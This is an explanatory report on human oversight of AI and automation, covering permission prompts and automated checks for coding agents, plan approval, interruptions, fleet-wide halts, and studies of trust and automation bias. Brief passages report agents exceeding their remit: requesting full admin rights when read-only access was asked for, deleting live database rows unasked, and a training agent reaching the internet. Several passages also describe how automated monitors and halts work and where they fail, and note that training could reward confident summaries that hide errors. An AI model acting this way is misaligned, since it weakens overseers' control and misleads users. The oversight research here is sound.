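- At level 4, the computer suggests one course of action.
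- At level 5, it carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
- At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before going ahead.
- At level 7, it acts and then informs the person.

The permission prompts that many AI agents show before they act are a form of level 5.

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) argues that such scales are a poor basis for designing teams, partly because the levels don't have a clear order. A computer that only lists options seems to have little power, but it may effectively make the decision if the person can't find out what it left off the list. A machine's autonomy also depends on how one defines the task. A car that can follow an empty road but can't deal with traffic is fully autonomous at the first task but not at the second.

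Johnson and colleagues also found a gap in the original description of level 6. The computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but the accompanying list of what the person and the computer do includes no stop function. The description also assumes that the person is monitoring the computer while it works. They would rather have designers list what the person and the machine need from each other at every step, such as the reasons for a choice or a report on progress.

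In a reply described by the National Academies committee, Endsley and the engineer David Kaber argue that levels of automation give vague words like "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let researchers test how automation affects awareness, workload and performance. A system can move between levels as conditions change. Designers also have to decide how much to automate whether or not they use a scale.

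Driving research gives this defense some support. Car engineers use their own scale, on which drivers have to watch the road at level 2 but can do other things at level 3. After adjusting for several other differences between experiments, Zhang and colleagues estimated a takeover time of 1.62 seconds at level 2 and 2.15 seconds at the higher levels. They suspect the difference comes partly from longer warnings and from drivers holding devices, so the level may be a proxy for things a designer could measure directly.

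The main weakness of the ten levels for timely control is that they don't specify any times. A computer that allows two seconds for a veto and one that allows two hours are both at level 6. Two seconds might be enough for a pilot already watching the right instrument, while two hours might not be enough for an official with 500 cases to review. The levels are useful for comparing experiments, but designers can't use them to show that a person will be able to step in.

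### Systems that respond to human reasons

The time budget covers stepping in while a system is running. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven have a broader account of meaningful human control, which also covers what people do beforehand. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe its two conditions:

- The tracking condition is that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation.
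- The tracing condition is that at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper technical and moral understanding of it, and that its behavior, abilities and possible effects can be traced back to that understanding.

They compare tracking to a thermometer, in which the mercury rises and falls with the temperature but does not respond to humidity. A car tracks the relevant reasons if it slows down because somebody is in the road, regardless of how its software has classified that person.

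Uber's car failed the tracking condition, because a person crossing the road made almost no difference to how it drove. Whether the tracing condition was met is harder to judge. Uber's engineers presumably understood the software, and Uber knew that pedestrians sometimes cross outside crosswalks, since its training prepared operators for them. The NTSB's report doesn't establish whether anyone put these facts together and realized what the car might do. The tracing condition requires only one such person, which is a low standard if that person is an engineer who never hears what happens on the road.

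On this account, people can control a system without being able to stop it in the moment. A car could meet both conditions if it reliably brakes for pedestrians and the engineers who built it understand how it does so and when it might fail, even though nobody inside could react as fast. An off switch isn't enough if the system does not respond to the reasons that matter and nobody understands what it might do.

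The account is less useful when reasons conflict. The 1-second delay did respond to a human reason, since violent braking for a false alarm can also injure people. Someone has to decide how to weigh rare collisions with pedestrians against more frequent false alarms before they can say that the car tracked the wrong reason. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that people will disagree about such questions, and that checking whether a system stays within its moral limits will not produce a yes-or-no answer.

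Their more practical rule is that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. Uber's operator had much responsibility and full authority. An attentive person would also have had the ability, so the operator's control was more than nominal. But Uber's plan relied on one person staying attentive through many trips in which almost nothing happened. Uber could have used the cameras inside its cars to check whether operators were doing so.

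## Approving, interrupting and stopping AI agents

The operator of a self-driving test car has to react while the car is moving, but an AI agent can stop and wait. If it asks permission before deleting a file, the file is safe until someone answers, even if that takes two days. A permission request therefore gives people time to decide, but this only helps if they read the request before clicking "approve".

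People control agents in four main ways:

| Form of control | What the person judges | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One command or file change | Before the action | So many requests that people stop reading them |
| Approving a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Before the work starts | The agent may not follow the plan |
| Interrupting a run | Work in progress | After some of the actions | Somebody has to be watching |
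| Halting everything | Whether an alarm is serious | After something has gone wrong | Useful work stops too, and any damage remains |

Most of the evidence comes from programming, where people use agents most.

### Approving each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, used to ask the user for approval by default before every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this as safe but points out that users can't start a large task and walk away, because the agent keeps stopping to ask.

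Frequent requests also lead to approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Users can avoid this by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage, but someone has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do. Users can also turn the requests off, but this is unsafe in most situations.

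In August 2026 Anthropic made another option, "auto mode", the default for individual and team subscribers. An automated system checks each action and blocks any that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change by reporting that users had been approving 97% of permission requests and starting a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks turned off.

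If 97 out of 100 commands are fine, a careful reviewer will approve 97 of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people are checking, researchers have to plant a command that they know is dangerous.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom an outside vendor recruited for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a specially built test environment, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, since only the text was different. Anthropic then ran its automated check on the same commands. It published the totals and the number of disagreements, which are enough to fill in the whole table:

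| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the automated check caught 937, or 89%. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have caught 943, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The 5% is rough because it rests on just those six commands, but it suggests that people were even less likely to notice the commands that the check missed.

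About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well throughout. Approval fatigue may explain the decline, but it can't be the main problem, because about five out of six testers approved the command even early in a session.

The artificial setting may explain part of the result, because the testers had none of their own work to lose. A developer guarding their company's customer database might well be more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results to justify a change that lets its agent work for longer without interruption. The catch rate also doesn't account for false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would score 100%. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the check would probably still catch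 more dangerous commands than people would in a more realistic test, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of the rate in real work.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The agent did something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary work than the experiment was, but an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own settings, so they may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects.

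The automated check makes mistakes too, missing 11% of the planted commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check on cases designed to make it fail, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Approving a plan

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely.

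They may well do so, but the two rates don't establish it, because a plan contains many decisions and a user might object to any of them. Suppose a plan has 16 steps and users object to each one 3% of the time, independently. The share of plans with at least one objection is then:

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

Users could therefore check each step of a plan no more carefully than they check a single command. They might also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because it is dangerous. The experiment planted dangerous commands only in requests for single actions, so it can't show whether people would have spotted them in a plan.

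A plan will probably still get more thought. Someone who spends three seconds on each of 100 requests spends five minutes in total. With the same five minutes for one plan, they can consider whether the steps make sense together, which is very hard to do when they see one command at a time.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used software agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so the agents were older than today's. The developers put a lot of effort into controlling the agent before it started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, drafted plans with it and split large tasks into small pieces they could test separately. One had learned not to leave an agent alone with a whole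 project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

The developers found it hard to know how much detail a plan needed. One gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent might write a program that only stops at T, when the developer wanted to let users set the length of the break. Someone could approve the plan without noticing that it allowed both readings.

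When reviewing finished work, several developers also relied on the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. This saves time but misses any step where the agent departed from the plan. Software can help by checking the agent's actions against the request. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

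### Interrupting a run

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run, possibly because they mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. When they did step in, their corrections didn't reliably work. One developer said that the agent didn't get back on track even with the right information, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

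Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. It divided sessions into turns, which start when Claude begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

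People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

The newer users in the first row had fewer than 50 previous sessions, and the experienced users had about 750. With full automatic approval, the agent acted without asking the user first.

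Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work, intervening when something goes wrong. The reasons for interruptions give this some support. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct Claude or provide technical information it lacked, which users could hardly do without following the work to some extent. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

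But the same figures are also consistent with experienced users checking less. New users who approve each action can reject a bad one before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would require more human input anyway. For example, a new user's agent might go wrong in 10 turns out of 100, and the user might interrupt five of those. An experienced user's agent, doing harder work, might go wrong in 30 turns out of 100, and the user might interrupt nine of those. Interruptions would almost double, but the share of errors the user catches would fall from 50% to 30%.

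Researchers would need to know how many errors people let through to decide between the two readings. The two averages may also come partly from different people, since some users may watch closely while others approve everything and leave. Among businesses and developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each one is less practical, but errors can also be harder to spot.

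An agent can also interrupt itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It usually stopped to offer a choice of approaches, request test results or clear up a vague instruction. An agent can stop to ask even when nobody is watching, but only if it detects that it is uncertain, so it won't ask when it is confidently wrong.

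### Halting everything

A company running thousands of AI agents needs to be able to interrupt more than one of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central system that can halt a research job. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system goes down. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to build in a stop button.

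A large group of agents can take many actions in thirty-five seconds. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. If each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 more actions before the halt took full effect. A halt also doesn't undo what the agents have already done.

The 35 seconds start only once a person or an automated monitor has decided to stop the job. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes how an agent in training gained limited access to the internet on September 20. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate 3 minutes later, but it took another 2.5 hours to stop the job. A faster halt would have made little difference if staff spent those hours working out what had happened, but it would have helped much more if they had already decided to stop the job and were looking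 for a way to do it. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so no person has to decide first in that case.

### Whether supervising agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that because of how companies build and use agents, supervising an agent damages the abilities people need to supervise it.

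Users have to get their own work done while judging whether the agent's plan, tools and results are sound, and the agent produces output faster than they can read it. So they take shortcuts, and approving requests becomes a habit. Over time, they also lose the skill needed to recognize a mistake, as Bainbridge warned about automation in general.

Mitchell and colleagues think training could then make the problem worse. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, and tired users approve anything that sounds confident, training will reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim. Such summaries will make it even harder for users to notice what is wrong.

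The evidence is strongest for the first part of this argument. In the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one developer struggled to change even a font size because an agent had written the code. Others felt they had to review everything again after each fix, in case the agent had changed other parts too. In Anthropic's experiment, people also approved commands they should have rejected.

The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. Much of it comes from other uses of AI or from people's own accounts of losing concentration. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that a programmer will miss a dangerous command. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, but that could be temporary tiredness rather than a loss of skill. The training loop is a plausible prediction, which Mitchell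 and colleagues call "potential".

They propose remedies both for the developers of agents and for the organizations that use them:

- Designers can add friction at important moments, for example by having people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent can finish a whole unit of work before asking for a review, so that people judge related changes together. Software can check anything that doesn't require judgment.
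- Organizations can plant known errors to find out whether reviewers are still paying attention. If they miss too many, they may need a break, a different task or more training.
- Managers can schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the work without AI and choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the output.
- They can also drop productivity targets that reward people for approving quickly.

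Anthropic's experiment, which used the planted-error method, gives some idea of how much the other remedies might achieve. If a break restored reviewers completely, they would presumably do about as well as testers early in a session, who caught 17% of the dangerous commands. Breaks alone are therefore unlikely to make approving every action a good safeguard. Changing which decisions people make, and how many, looks more promising, though nobody has tested all the remedies together. Mitchell and colleagues also accept that people may dislike the added friction, and that measuring how carefully they review is a form of workplace surveillance.

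One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorize actions, often as part of a long plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Anthropic's usage data gives the objection some support because experienced users supervise differently, but it doesn't show that they supervise better.

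Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records of what the agent did will solve the problem, but an explanation is only useful to someone with the attention and knowledge to assess it. They reject the idea that better-behaved agents will soon make oversight unnecessary, because that would require progress nobody has yet demonstrated.

Automated checks fit quite well with these proposals, which already include having software check what doesn't need judgment. The case for using them on routine commands is strong, because they don't get tired and, in Anthropic's experiment, one caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. The experiment also strengthens Anthropic's argument against requiring a person to approve every action, which is that such rules would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

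But automated checks don't remove the problem that Mitchell and colleagues describe. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user may then have to judge an unusually difficult case after hours without reviewing any actions. The check may also be weakest where the agent is weakest, because both come from the same company and language models from one developer tend to share more errors. A catch rate from a single session also doesn't measure whether programmers will still understand their own systems after a year of leaving command approval to software.

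People would use their attention better if software checked routine commands and they reviewed plans and actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude produced that estimate, so it may be off, and some reversible actions also do serious harm. But if the estimate is roughly right, a person who reviewed only the irreversible actions would get about eight requests for every 1,000 actions, few enough to read properly. Occasionally planting an error in the requests would show whether the person was reading them properly.

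## Calibrated trust: knowing when to rely on the AI

Someone who reviews only an agent's irreversible actions still has to decide how closely to check each one. They will miss errors, such as an email to the wrong customer, if they trust the agent too much, and waste time redoing work that was fine if they trust it too little.

Trustworthiness is how well an AI does its job, trust is a person's attitude towards the AI, and reliance is what the person does with its output. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The paper is about automation in general, but researchers now apply its definition to AI.

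Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. A pilot who trusts an autopilot may not have time to switch it on, and a clerk may have to use a program despite distrusting it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Lee and See cite a study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behavior and performed exactly as well.

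In another study that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught more of the automation's failures than people who scored low (53% versus 19%). Asking people how much they trust an AI is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will catch its mistakes.

### What it means for trust to match the AI

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced the terms "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is that some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

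According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers ignore how rare the problem is. As with the flight-delay predictions, most warnings of a rare problem can be false even if the system is fairly accurate. An operator who expects the next alarm to be false may be judging the odds correctly, but ignoring it could still be a serious mistake if a real fault might kill someone.

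Lee and See describe several ways in which trust can match or fail to match a system:

- Calibration is how well the level of trust corresponds to what the system can do.
- Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's ability changes. Someone who trusts a system that is right 95% of the time almost as little as one that is right 60% of the time has poor resolution.
- Functional specificity means trusting each part of a system separately, for example trusting an X-ray AI to find fractures but not tumors.
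- Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes over time and between situations, such as when a scan is blurred.

They also list three kinds of information that trust can rest on: how well the system has done (performance), how it works (process), and what its designers built it for (purpose). Suppose developers train an AI on the heart sounds of people aged 21 and under. It might have an excellent record on children, but a doctor who knew its purpose would be careful about using it on a 70-year-old patient.

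### Following the AI in 80 cases out of 100

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Three people each follow it on 80 questions and give the opposite answer on the other 20. The first chooses the 80 at random, the second has some idea of when the AI is wrong, and the third always knows when it is wrong.

| How the person chooses | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Final score | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
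|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68 | 0 | -0.84 |
| With some idea | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84 | 1.53 | -0.51 |
| Perfectly | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 100 | 4.48 | -0.26 |

All three rely on the AI 80% of the time, which matches how often it is right, so their reliance looks perfectly calibrated on average. But the person who chooses at random accepts 16 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones. Someone who can't tell when the AI is right does worse by matching its overall accuracy than by following it every time, which would have scored 80 here.

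The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The hit rate H is the share of right answers that the person follows, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong answers that they follow. A function z converts each rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

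d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c, measures their general bias. It is negative if they lean towards following the AI and positive if they lean towards rejecting it.

The person who chooses perfectly has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0%, which would make d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends the usual correction of adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. The hit rate becomes 80.5 ÷ 81 and the false-alarm rate 0.5 ÷ 21. That paper counts catching an error as the hit, which leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c.

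It also describes over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, so the right amount of bias depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the person with some idea of when the AI is wrong becomes stricter without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They might follow about 62 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Their score falls from 84 to 78, because they reject 18 right answers instead of 8. But if accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm falls from 48 units (8 × 5 + 8) to 38 (4 × 5 + 18).

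Telling people to be more careful can therefore help when the stakes are high, but it only moves their criterion for accepting an answer. To accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, people need higher sensitivity, which means being better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### When people would have agreed anyway

A person can score well on these measures without judging the AI at all. For example, a doctor might never look at the AI's answers and get 70% of yes-or-no cases right, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. The doctor's answers will then match 70% of the AI's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, giving a d′ of about 1.05. This score comes entirely from the doctor's own accuracy on the cases.

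To separate the two, researchers can ask for an answer before and after people see the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures of this kind:

- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI is right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they started out right and the AI is wrong.

Researchers don't agree on the terms for reliance on AI. Suppose someone starts out wrong, sees the AI's right answer and adopts it. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), one school calls this "appropriate reliance", another "correct AI reliance" and a third "beneficial over-reliance". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found ten studies in the first school, ten in the second and two in the third. Studies' results may therefore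 seem contradictory only because their definitions differ.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. Treating these averages as a hit rate of 34% and a false-alarm rate of 20% gives a d′ of about 0.4, meaning people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.6, meaning they leaned towards their own answer.

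In these datasets, ignoring good advice caused a larger loss than accepting bad advice. This complicates the usual worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. However, the AI was right in 77% of cases, and people might behave differently with an AI that fails more often or that they have strong reasons to believe.

### Physicians and an AI that got steadily worse

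Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when an accurate AI system starts to fail. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had set its recommendations by hand so that 90% were correct in the first ten cases, then 60%, then 50%, and finally none.

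In the last ten cases, the picture of the heartbeat also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half had to classify the sound themselves before seeing the recommendation, and could then change their answer.

The participants' average score fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so participants agreed with it 42% of the time in the last block. Some of that agreement would have happened anyway, since people also make mistakes without help. But those who classified the sounds first did not get worse at it over time, and in the last three blocks the final scores were below people's unassisted scores.

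Having both people and the AI involved was a disadvantage throughout. Participants did worse than the AI in the first block, and the AI lowered their performance after that, although they caught some of the errors once it became unreliable.

Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale while the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 0%, which is very poor resolution in Lee and See's terms. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned a decline when asked an open question, and 37.5% did when asked specifically about changes. People who classified the sounds first also became less confident in their own unaided answers, even though those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the stated 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

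A real malfunction would probably look different. Few systems go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and doctors normally have a patient in front of them and other tests to consult. They also have less time and more distractions. The study doesn't give a failure rate for hospitals, but it shows that medical training and a blatant malfunction aren't enough to make people notice.

### Physicians and a flawed chatbot

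In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with a chatbot, which gives reasons as well as a verdict. They asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to work through six written cases in 75 minutes. The physicians could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group got the original recommendations, and the other got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

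Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group must have got only about 62% of the flawed ones right.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, but the trial can't isolate that effect. In three cases, the second group received bad advice where the first group received good advice. Even physicians who ignored every flawed recommendation might have scored lower than those who saw a correct answer. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the gap came from being misled.

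### Whether the label "AI" makes a difference

Wrong advice from a colleague can mislead people too. To test whether people correct an AI less than they correct a colleague, researchers have to keep the mistake the same and change only who supposedly made it.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly given by either a colleague or an algorithm. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

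When the original mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a person ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. Those who thought it came from an algorithm ended up about 0.3 points (22%) further away, after adjusting for teachers' backgrounds. When the original mark was too lenient, whether teachers thought it came from a person or an algorithm made no clear difference, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

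The label made less difference than the wrong mark itself. The original error was 3 points, and teachers correcting a human colleague's harsh mark were still 1.4 points off, even though the right answers were marked in front of them. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes a similar result for chest X-rays. Incorrect advice misled physicians whether it supposedly came from an AI or a radiologist, especially those with less expertise in the task.

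Goulas and colleagues explain the effect on harsh marks mainly by how able and responsible the teachers thought the grader was. That explanation is shaky because teachers rated these qualities after giving their mark, and on average they rated the human grader as more able than the algorithm in both scenarios. Those ratings are hard to reconcile with the idea that teachers deferred to the algorithm because it seemed more competent.

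The effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they do not suggest that people who are comfortable with technology are better at catching its errors.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Researchers have tried many ways to improve reliance, with mixed results. Among the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five reported a negative effect and six reported no explicit effect.

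One popular idea is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that the AI's answer doesn't shape how they look at the evidence. In the heart-sound study, there was no sign that this helped. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52% and the others 65%. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap could easily be chance, and over all four blocks the groups did about equally well, so judging first probably didn't do harm either.

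A small experiment on timing by Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, is more encouraging. It had 17 people search for targets from a simulated drone. When a fast AI gave a wrong cue immediately, people were right 50.2% of the time. When a slower AI gave a wrong cue after a delay, they were right 61.1% of the time, perhaps because they had already formed an impression. When the cues were right, they also did slightly better with the slower AI (90.3% compared with 87.1%). By the measures above, d′ rose from about 1.1 to 1.6 while the criterion hardly moved. But the slower AI was also more accurate, so people may have treated its cues differently for that reason.

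Judging first can also make people stubborn. In the datasets where this happened, they adopted only 34% of the AI's right answers when they had disagreed with them. Berger and colleagues propose keeping the first judgment but taking the final decision away from the person who made it. The person and the AI answer independently. If they agree, the answer stands. If not, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

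Across the ten datasets the AI was right and the person wrong in about 21 out of 100 cases, and the reverse in about 13. This is how many of those 34 disagreements each method would settle correctly, using the average rates:

| Who settles the disagreement | Correct when the AI is right | Correct when the AI is wrong | Settled correctly, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's answer | 34% | 80% | 17.5 |
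| A second person, without seeing it | 71% | 47% | 21 |
| Nobody: the AI's answer always wins | 100% | 0% | 21 |

The tie-breaker beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. But on these averages, always siding with the AI would have settled at least as many disagreements correctly. The tie-breaker's advantage over full automation is that a person agrees with every final answer, though it requires asking a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The method also depends on people being good at the task. On the hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time, it did worse than AI advice with an explanation.

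### Showing how sure the AI is

Another remedy is to tell people how likely the AI is to be right in each case, which could raise their sensitivity directly. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

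This is one of the better results for any remedy, but the true effect could be small. The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it isn't clear which helped. The heart-sound study suggests that an overall accuracy figure can do harm if the system later gets worse, because people may go on believing the figure.

The light depended on ratings of each recommendation by three AI models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 also powered the chatbot. This method works for errors that researchers have planted, because the models didn't make them. It may work less well for a model's own mistakes, since language models tend to share errors. Physicians might then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis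 and trust it more than they would have without the light.

Explanations are a less reliable guide than confidence ratings. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people using an AI tool for skin conditions, in which persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

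*Explain To Decide* (2023) cites a study in which explanations affected how often people switched to the AI's right answers, but had no significant effect on how often they kept their own right answers when the AI was wrong. This suggests that explanations can persuade people to accept correct advice without helping them reject incorrect advice.

Some designs calibrate trust better than others. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Relevant explanations, confidence signals and feedback on the system's performance all contributed. Three of those 11 studies also found over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

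### Training and warnings

All the physicians in Qazi's first trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, but they still scored lower when its advice was flawed. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse.

General training may not be specific enough. Knowing that chatbots make mistakes can change how readily someone accepts their answers, but it won't help them identify which of six diagnoses is wrong. Lee and See report better results from teaching people the specific conditions in which a system fails. Air traffic controllers who received such training on their decision aids trusted them more appropriately, and pilots who knew that a display was only partly reliable divided their attention better between it and the raw data.

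Practice without the system may also help. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, people monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks. Taking over the monitoring by hand for 10 minutes made them substantially better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards.

A warning is much easier to provide than a course. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning can reduce how much people adopt an AI's bias. But as with general training, if a warning that applies equally to every answer only makes people more suspicious, they will also reject more correct answers.

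### Trust after the AI makes a mistake

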